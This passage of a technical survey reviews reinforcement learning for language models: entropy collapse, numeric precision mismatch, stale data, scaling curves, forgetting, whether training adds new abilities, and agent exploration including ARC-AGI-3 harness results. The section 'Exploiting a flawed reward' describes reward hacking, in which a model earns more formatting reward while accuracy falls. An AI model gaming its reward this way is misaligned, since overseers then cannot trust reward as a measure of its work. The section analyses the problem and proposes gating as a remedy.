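*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it. Too much entropy is also harmful. In Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, the first version of a search agent lost its entropy, and the next two had an entropy explosion. Clip-higher alone didn't fix the agent. With Clip-Cov, entropy still swung up and down, but the swings died away.

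Researchers also disagree about how much entropy itself matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings and questions whether entropy directly affects performance. The formula above is a correlation, and a model that has learned the right answers should be less varied than one that is still guessing. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a better reason for concern. It finds that models with a more severe entropy collapse are also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy less well.

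### Different probabilities from the same weights

Most training systems use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to calculate the updates. Both load the same weights but add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that data that look on-policy are therefore off-policy.

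The differences are small for each token but can build up. If one program gave every token in a 10,000-token attempt a probability 0.1% lower than the other did, their probabilities for the whole attempt would differ by a factor of over 20,000. If the differences were equally likely to be positive or negative, they would mostly cancel, and the probabilities for the whole attempt would typically differ by about 10%.

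*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch between training and inference to BF16, the number format that most developers use for training. BF16 covers a much wider range than FP16 but has only 128 values between 1 and 2, while FP16 has 1,024. Pretraining benefits from the wider range, but by the time reinforcement learning starts, the model's numbers have settled into a known range and the extra precision is more useful. The paper recommends using FP16 for both training and inference.

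Khatri and colleagues instead used 32-bit numbers only in the model's final layer. With this change to an early version of their training recipe, the score at which they expected training to level off rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Their finished recipe used a loss function that was less sensitive to rounding errors. With that recipe, the change made little difference to a model of the same size, but it did help a larger model.

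*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* presents FP16 as a replacement for more complicated corrections. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several of these. A common one multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probabilities in training and inference, and caps the ratio so that no single token dominates. This corrects for the mismatch in the probability of the next token, but not in the probability of the text before it.

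Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can make the generation and training programs choose different ones. Developers can record the choices made during generation and reuse them in training.

### Stale data

Even with identical arithmetic, the data can come from an out-of-date policy. Generating long attempts takes most of the computing power, and waiting for the slowest attempt before every update would leave many GPUs idle. Khatri and colleagues generated attempts on 64 of their 80 GPUs while training on the other 16. The generating GPUs switched to new weights as soon as they were ready, even in the middle of an attempt, so the beginning and end of one attempt could come from different policies.

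To limit the damage, the training program had to wait whenever it got more than a set number of updates ahead. Limits of four and eight worked equally well. The researchers compared this with the more usual method of generating a large batch and then making several updates on it. Both reached about the same final performance, but the continuous method needed less computation, partly because the chips spent less time waiting.

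How the loss handles stale tokens also matters. Under GRPO's clipping, a token whose probability has already moved past the limit in the favoured direction contributes nothing to the update. Another loss, CISPO, caps the token's weight instead, so the model still learns from it. Switching to CISPO substantially raised the early recipe's expected ceiling. In the finished recipe, both losses had about the same ceiling, but CISPO reached it more efficiently.

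### Exploiting a flawed reward

A model can also get better at earning the reward without getting better at the task. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for good formatting. At first, 60% of answers are correct and 20% are well formatted, for an average reward of 0.7. If training reduces the share of correct answers to 40% but makes every answer well formatted, the average reward rises to 0.9. Further training on this reward would not push the model to undo the change, because undoing it would lower the average.

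A partial remedy is to gate the reward, so that formatting earns points only when the answer is correct. If formatting and correctness are independent, the average reward in the example then falls from 0.66 to 0.60, and training would no longer favour the change. Verma recommends gating after a run of his in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Exploitation can therefore go on for a long time without showing up in the reward curve, but one practitioner's experience with small models can't establish how often it does.

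Training reward can also rise more than ability even when answers are graded correctly. Ye and colleagues trained two models on an arithmetic puzzle, and every ten steps they discarded all but the largest component of the change in the weights. Training rewards were clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on new puzzles was almost the same. Part of the usual rise in reward therefore seems to come from fitting the training problems. Discarding the smaller components made the models do worse on a safety test, though, so it isn't a practical fix.

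### Can developers predict a long run?

Khatri and colleagues combined some of these remedies, including the 32-bit final layer, CISPO and the removal of uninformative groups, and tested the combination in long runs. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with eight billion weights already trained by SFT on written reasoning. Their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of attempts reached the length limit and the usable part of each batch shrank. Their final recipe, ScaleRL, remained stable throughout a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

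Its progress was also predictable. The researchers fitted the pass rate $R$ on held-out problems to a curve that depends on the computation $C$:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. For the longest run, $B$ was 1.7, so four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 91% of the total gain and ten times gives 98%. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate leveled off near 65%. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

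This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on a language model can be stable. It is also evidence that the gains level off, at least for one model and a fixed set of problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the computation. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and each was a single question with a checkable answer. Khatri and colleagues leave the study of agents that act over many turns to future work.

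Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested predictions on a wider range of tasks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 200 steps, fitted curves to the results, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The curves predicted the later results well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning.

They also fitted a simpler formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of computation adds the same amount. Up to step 200, it was often almost indistinguishable from the curve above. After that, a model trained only on mathematics followed the simpler formula more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. A developer couldn't have told from the first 200 steps which run was approaching its limit.

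### Forgetting

Training can be stable on its own task and still damage a model's other abilities. Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage than SFT, and the theory behind Cheng and colleagues' experiments may explain why.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. Reinforcement learning with a very weak penalty for diverging from the starting policy removes the failures and keeps the ratio between the methods, so A rises to 67% and B to 33%. SFT on demonstrations that all use method B raises B to 100%. Both trained models always succeed, but the SFT model has changed much more.

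Researchers measure such changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical. It is 0.51 for the first model and 1.61 for the second. No policy that always succeeds can have a divergence below 0.51. If there is no penalty, the theory predicts that reinforcement learning settles on method A alone. That policy has a divergence of 0.92, so it is still closer to the starting model than the result of SFT is.

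Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that a model forgets less when trained on-policy than when trained on demonstrations. Many policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to lead to one close to the original, because it can only reinforce what the model already does, while demonstrations may include things the model would hardly ever do.

The experiments only partly support this. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics, using either reinforcement learning (GRPO) or SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model. SFT made Gemma worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen lost less, probably because the solutions came from a closely related model. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting, but it was less widespread. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse, even though both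 trained on the same problems. On one difficult science test, Qwen did better after SFT than after reinforcement learning.

Cheng and colleagues also cite *Retaining by Doing*, which identifies on-policy data as a major reason why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. If so, fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions, as STaR does, should also reduce forgetting somewhat.

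## Does reinforcement learning add abilities that pretraining did not supply?

A stable training run can still produce a model that solves the same problems as before, only more reliably. Reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own attempts, so how far it can take the model beyond pretraining depends on how often the starting model succeeds and whether practice on problems it can solve helps with those it can't.

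### What the base model has to supply

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that learning takes a lot of computation if the base model rarely produces good responses. In their setting, a learner receives prompts, samples responses from the model, and can ask a verifier to score them. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the best policy is

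$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which this policy raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The best policy then gives the good response almost all the probability. If the base model gave that response a probability of one in a thousand, the coefficient is about 1,000, and if it gave one in a million, the coefficient is about a million. So the coefficient is roughly the number of samples a learner must draw from the base model before the good response appears.

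Foster and colleagues separately count the responses a learner samples and the scores it receives. Poor coverage doesn't necessarily increase the number of scores needed. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features of a response, scores for a few dozen well-chosen responses are enough to estimate the weights. The learner can then predict the score of any response, but it still has to find a high-scoring one among an enormous number of possible texts.

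That search is what takes the computation. For rewards up to 1 and enough features, the number of samples $T_{\text{comp}}$ must be at least on the order of

$$\min\big\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}$$

unless the learner scores at least an eighth of all possible responses. The second term is there because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the base model.

In the proof, a single hidden response earns a high reward. The learner may sample from any policy, but a policy that is only partly right is still very unlikely to produce that response. The learner therefore has to either search exponentially many policies or keep sampling from the base model until the response appears.

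Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation grows with coverage as the bound requires. It samples many responses from the base model but uses the verifier to score a response only if its features differ enough from those of responses already scored. More sampling therefore doesn't require more scoring, which helps when the verifier is a slow proof checker or a person.

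Exploring in smaller steps weakens the requirement. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half of the time, the coverage coefficient is about a million for the whole solution but only 2 for a single step. Under an extra assumption, the amount of computation needed depends on this token-level coverage instead. The learner must be able to return to a partial answer and continue from there, which is easy with text but often impossible in the outside world. The features of a partial answer must also predict how good an answer it can lead to, which they don't on the silent combination lock, because nothing shows that a half-correct sequence is on the right track.

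These results cover a simplified model, similar to a network in which training changes only the last layer. The lower bound is also a worst case, and its proof uses a hidden response toward which the model can't make gradual progress. With real problems, practice on easy ones may raise the probability of solving a hard one long before the model first solves it.

### The case that training only sharpens

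*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the problems that base models and models trained with reinforcement learning could solve when given the same large number of attempts. For mathematics, it used Llama-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which other researchers had trained with GRPO directly from the base models. For programming and visual problems, reinforcement learning had started from models that already had further training, such as instruction training.

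The trained models did better with one attempt. But as the number of attempts $k$ grew, the base models caught up, usually when $k$ was in the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$. Two other trained models began almost 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind.

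Yue and colleagues also tracked one training run, in which pass@256 kept falling as pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved.

Loss of entropy explains only part of this. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Changing the algorithm didn't help much either. With each of the six they tried, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if the base model sets an upper limit, training remained far below it.

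Their claim that the trained models' solutions already existed in the base model is harder to establish. They measured how well the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted its trained version's answers to two AIME problems, using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the tokens are on average. These answers were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own. But an average over a long text can hide one very unlikely token that the solution depends on. In a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2, lowering one token's probability to one in a million would raise the perplexity only to about 1.22, yet the base model would almost never write that answer.

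Supervised learning from a stronger model gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every $k$ that Yue and colleagues tested. But DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the methods the smaller model picked up originally came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

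Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might change it. *ProRL* (2025) argues for longer training, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* as evidence that longer, carefully controlled runs can expand the range of problems a model solves. Longer training alone can't be enough, though, because pass@256 fell throughout the run that Yue and colleagues followed.

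### Where in an answer the improvement comes from

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual choices that make a trained model better. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no SFT. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then used both models to generate each answer. At each position, a program compared the two models' most likely tokens. If they matched, the base model sampled the next token. If they differed, the program inserted the trained model's most likely token. The program inserted only about 4% of tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the improvement from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

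The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per answer, and the result doesn't show that a handful of words made the difference. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Each inserted token also affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

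The trained model usually starts with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its pass@1 to 13.2%, about a third of the improvement. When the program also inserted the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed, pass@1 reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices were better, not just less random. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work. It must select moments when a pause is useful, since inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's pass@1 to 4.5%.

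Zhang and colleagues also tested whether favouring the base model's most likely answers would work as well as reinforcement learning. They used power sampling, which aims to draw whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of the probability the base model gives them. On the easier MATH-500 test, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the improvement from reinforcement learning for three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, although more of its answers hit the length limit before finishing. So reinforcement learning did more than make the base model's likely answers more likely, which is reasonable because its rewards came from an answer key.

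They then drew up to 512 samples per problem. These are the results, in percent:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with inserted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The first two columns reproduce the pattern Yue and colleagues found, with the base model catching up to the trained model at 256 attempts. The last column suggests that much of the improvement in accuracy doesn't depend on the trained model's loss of variety. At 256 attempts, the last column's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. A model with eight billion weights showed a similar pattern.

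Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced. Their combined system uses two models at every step, and a limited number of samples can't show everything a model might write.

### Does fine-tuning cause the sharpening?

Bansal and colleagues argue that the order of training causes the sharpening, since their one-billion-weight model showed it only when SFT came before reinforcement learning. They suspect that after a model has trained on solutions to the same questions during SFT, it mostly refines those solutions during reinforcement learning and finds few others.

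One study tested how early reinforcement learning can start. After only 4 billion of the 50 billion pretraining tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, it matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, even though it gave the model no written solutions. However, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve while others that differed only in their random seed succeeded. The 18% figure comes from the successful runs.

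Early success also depended on the difficulty of the problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than SFT. A larger model with four billion weights, pretrained on the same text, started with higher scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining made the gain much larger, and direct reinforcement learning then matched SFT. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training did not change the final result.

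This fits the idea that coverage matters, since mathematical text makes correct solutions more likely before reinforcement learning starts. Checkpoints that started with a higher pass@k also generally ended with a higher one. But using a larger model raised the starting score without increasing the gain, so the starting score can't fully explain the gain.

SFT doesn't always reduce variety, either. The basic version used one written solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues trained the model on all the solutions they had, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32. In another experiment, they averaged the updates from SFT and reinforcement learning at every step. Averaging gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1.

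The main weakness of the evidence for expansion is that Bansal and colleagues measured pass@k only up to $k = 32$. In the table above, Zhang and colleagues' trained model was still more than eight points ahead at 64 attempts and lost its lead only at 256, so it would also have counted as a case of expansion if they had stopped at 32. They used no SFT, and neither did the developers of most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested. SFT may make sharpening appear at a lower $k$, but sharpening can happen without it.

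### How better steps can make a new ability

Many problems consist of steps that also occur in other problems, but the debate so far treats each problem as a single unit. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on single steps and tested them on problems with two to five steps.

To prevent the models from recalling answers, the researchers used four artificial symbol systems, each with its own rules. In one, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds two groups of three letters position by position, going back to A after Z. For example, ACZ plus BBC is BDB. Longer problems add several groups in a row. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps. Most of these models were already instruction-tuned.

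Success rates on single steps multiply across a problem, as they do when errors compound. Suppose a model gets each step right 30% of the time and a problem has five steps. The model solves the problem in about 0.24% of attempts ($0.3^5$) and has a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on single steps to 70%, it solves the problem in 17% of attempts ($0.7^5$). Training would then have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but expanded the set of five-step problems it can solve in 128 attempts.

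The experiment found this for some of the problems. Before training, the models failed many of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these in at least one of eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

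A sceptic could object that the model already had the ability before reinforcement learning, but this objection is weaker for longer problems. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 91% chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it would succeed about once in 30 billion attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed about a third of the time. The model with 30% accuracy per step can solve the problem only in the sense that any model gives every text some probability.

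The experiment also shows a way around the coverage theorem's worst case. The models didn't need to find a complete five-step solution by chance, because they were rewarded for each step separately. But Wang and colleagues had to supply the single-step problems and their answers. Fewer than a quarter of the problems that had seemed impossible became reliably solvable. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some steps they had previously mastered, because training maximised the average reward and did not protect each skill individually.

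### What pass@k can and can't show

Neither a rise nor a fall in pass@k at a large $k$ directly shows whether the model has learned a new method.

With many attempts, a model can also be right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Some correct answers were lucky guesses, but luck doesn't explain the whole pattern. The base models also caught up in programming, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

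Failing every attempt is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. A model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a true success rate as high as 2.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Even at a rate of 0.6%, it would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in another 128 attempts. Researchers who select problems that a model never solved and then retest it should therefore expect it to solve some of them without any further training.

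An average can also hide gains. Suppose a trained model can no longer solve ten problems that the base model could, but can solve five that the base model could not. Its pass@k would be lower than the base model's. Comparing the two models on each problem would reveal the five gains, as long as there were enough samples to rule out chance.

The base model's score depends on the prompt as well. Zhang and colleagues raised their base model's pass@16 on AIME from 30% to 35% by making its responses start with "Alright". Differences between evaluations can be far larger. Zhang and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 76% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B-Base, while Cai and colleagues report 20% for a model they call Qwen3-8B. If an evaluation understates what the starting model can do, then training that only fixes the format or length of its answers can appear to add a new ability.

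Finally, a high pass@256 is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this, but someone with 256 different answers to a medical question usually can't. When answers can't be checked, raising pass@1 can make a long task practical. An agent that has to solve ten problems in a row without checking its answers succeeds about once in ten billion attempts if its pass@1 is 10%, and 35% of the time if it is 90%.

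### When no attempt succeeds

Transfer from easier problems can't help if the model fails those too, because GRPO then provides no training signal. Developers then have to temporarily make success more likely or show the model a solution.

Cai and colleagues describe earlier work on a reverse curriculum, in which the model starts from a late stage of a correct solution and then practises from progressively earlier stages. On a 20-step combination lock, an agent that starts after 18 correct presses succeeds by chance a quarter of the time. This method requires a known correct solution.

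In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) instead put two worked examples of similar problems in half of the prompts at the start of training. That share fell steadily to zero, so by the end the model had to work without examples. Unlike the hints in STaR, the examples don't reveal the answer.

On a word-sorting task, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded 1.3% of the time without examples in the prompt and 8.7% with them. At those rates, the share of eight-attempt groups with at least one success would rise from about 10% to 52%. The update makes the successful answer more likely when the examples are present, but the improvement has to carry over to prompts without them. This is probably why mixing both kinds of prompts from the start works well. After training that included examples, the model sorted 75.7% of the lists correctly,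 compared with 53.3% after ordinary GRPO.

The method made a larger relative difference for Q, a programming language with little public code. Ordinary GRPO taught a model with seven billion weights to write valid Q code 89% of the time, but only 5.0% of its programs passed all the tests. When training included examples, 26.3% passed all the tests. The starting model had never solved a test problem completely, although it had been pretrained on Q code and received partial credit for each test case it passed.

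With GRPO, the examples improved performance on all ten combinations of model and reasoning task, sometimes by only one or two points. With RLOO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, they improved performance on three of five tasks but worsened it on the other two, in one case from 8.7% success to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues suspect a poor match between the examples and the tasks. They report success rates but not pass@k at large $k$, so their results can't show whether the models gained new abilities or only learned to use existing ones more reliably.

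Cai and colleagues did measure large $k$, but their method gives the model more help. They sampled each training problem 256 times to find the limit of what the model could solve. In each of three rounds, they selected ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it had just failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran GRPO on a wider set.

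They tried this on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting a problem once for each model that failed it, the starting models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these, but 350 problems remained unsolved, so the trained models must have failed 38 that the starting models could solve. The counts for some models don't match the paper's pass rates, although the totals are close.

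The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely around the average. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered the Llama model's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Qwen3-8B's starting scores were suspiciously low, so some of its gain may come from better formatting or from answers that fit the length limit.

The curriculum result is evidence that a training process can expand what a model solves, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone. The model could have learned the missing methods from the teacher's solutions, and reinforcement learning could then have made its use of them reliable. The main comparison doesn't include a model that was shown those solutions but had no reinforcement learning afterwards, which would show how much each contributed.

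## Can language models explore and improve in unfamiliar environments?

Most of the evidence about sharpening and expansion comes from problems like those in math competitions. These problems include all the information the solver needs, so a model can in principle reach the answer by thinking alone. But in an unfamiliar environment, a model has to act to find out what the problem is.

### What an environment adds

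A player in an unfamiliar game may find a lever that will either open a gate or flood the room. The player can't work out which by reasoning, and has to pull the lever to find out. If the room floods, there may be no way to drain it. If the gate is in another room, the player may not notice that it opened until many turns later. The player may not even know that the goal is to get through the gate.

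Practical tasks have the same features. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web form that seems to go through, although the agent never learns whether it filled in each field correctly. An agent practising on a real online shop also can't take back a purchase and try again, whereas developers can give a model the same mathematics problem 16 times without risk.

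In such settings an action can be useful for what it reveals, even if it brings the player no closer to the goal. Researchers call this exploration. A good player has to balance exploring against using the best option found so far, because each turn used for one is unavailable for the other.

### Slot machines

The simplest test of this balance is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. It has no hidden rooms or delayed rewards.

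Suppose machine A pays a coin on half of all pulls and machine B on 80%. A greedy player tries each machine once and then always picks the one with the higher average. In 10% of games, A pays on its first pull and B doesn't. B's average is then 0 and A's can never fall that low, so the player never tries B again. Over 1,000 pulls, the player earns about 300 fewer coins than it would by always picking B. An "epsilon-greedy" player instead picks a machine at random on, say, one pull in ten. This player usually discovers the mistake within about 100 pulls. After that, the random picks cost about 15 coins per 1,000 pulls.

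Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, asked whether language models explore when they can learn only from the record of past choices in their input. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined three ways models fail. One is greediness, as in the example. Another is frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the input. Next-token training might well produce this tendency, since text often continues the pattern it began with. The third is the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model has the knowledge it needs but doesn't act on it.

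Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on their own written reasoning in bandits and tic-tac-toe. The models explored more, and the gap between knowing and doing narrowed. Reinforcement learning reduces entropy in mathematics, but it can encourage exploration in a bandit because trying another machine early can raise the score of the same attempt. A model solving a mathematics problem gets no extra reward for trying a different approach from its other attempts, because each attempt is scored separately.

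*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found a knowing-doing gap in Atari games too. Models that could read the screen often seemed to understand a game at a high level but couldn't carry out the precise movements it required. In text environments, their performance depended heavily on explicit instructions, which suggests they would struggle in environments without them.

The same paper also tested a hybrid in which a language model guided a conventional reinforcement learning agent. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, this guidance made learning much faster. The paper treats Freeway as a best case, because the model's general advice was sound and the agent only had to learn how to carry it out. Imitation gave reinforcement learning a similar head start in Minecraft.

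### Games without instructions

These experiments predate the models of 2026, which have faced a harder test. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning.

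The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has several levels, and the later ones combine mechanics from earlier levels. Random play sometimes beats the first level, but the designers checked that a million random steps wouldn't beat any of the others.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If people typically need $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

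$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If $h$ is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The testers stop the model at five times the human number of actions, so a model that tries everything scores almost nothing. Later levels also count for more, so a model that finishes only the first two of five levels, taking twice as many actions as people do, scores 5% for the game.

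The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it required only two of the ten members of the public who tried each game to finish it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that reasoning models do well only where pretraining has covered the subject and their answers can be checked automatically. It added that language models without extended reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of static puzzles, which take people about 30 seconds each. So the higher scores that followed are not evidence of what prediction alone can do.

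The scores rose within six months:

| Model | Month (2026) | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | official | semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | official | semi-private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | official | semi-private | 30.16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | official | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's own | public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard (official) | semi-private | 62.7% |
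| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |

The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private games, which are unpublished and harder than the 25 public ones. OpenAI's 38.3% is therefore not comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, although news reports compared them.

### What the harness keeps

A harness is the program that connects a model to an environment. It gives the model the current frame, passes the chosen action to the game, and sets how much of the history to include in the next input. The included history matters a great deal because the weights don't change during play, so the model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its input.

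According to OpenAI, the official harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept only GPT-5.6 Sol's past moves and the short notes with them, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, so the start of a level could be dropped from the history before the model finished it.

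OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, in which the model summarises the history when it grows too long instead of losing the oldest part. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both kinds of harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's scores depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

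| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses this comparison to argue that the harness mattered more than the reasoning.

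The headline is overstated, though. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and makes no moves; it only returns to the model what the model had already worked out. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with retained reasoning and compaction in July, but scored only 38.3% on easier games. Astra therefore needed both a good memory and an ability the earlier model lacked.

The gap of 37 points between Astra's best scores suggests that much of the remaining difficulty in the Standard harness was knowing what to write down. The odd result at low effort fits this explanation. A model with no private reasoning may think in its visible reply, which the harness can carry forward, while a model with a little may do some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't test this, though.

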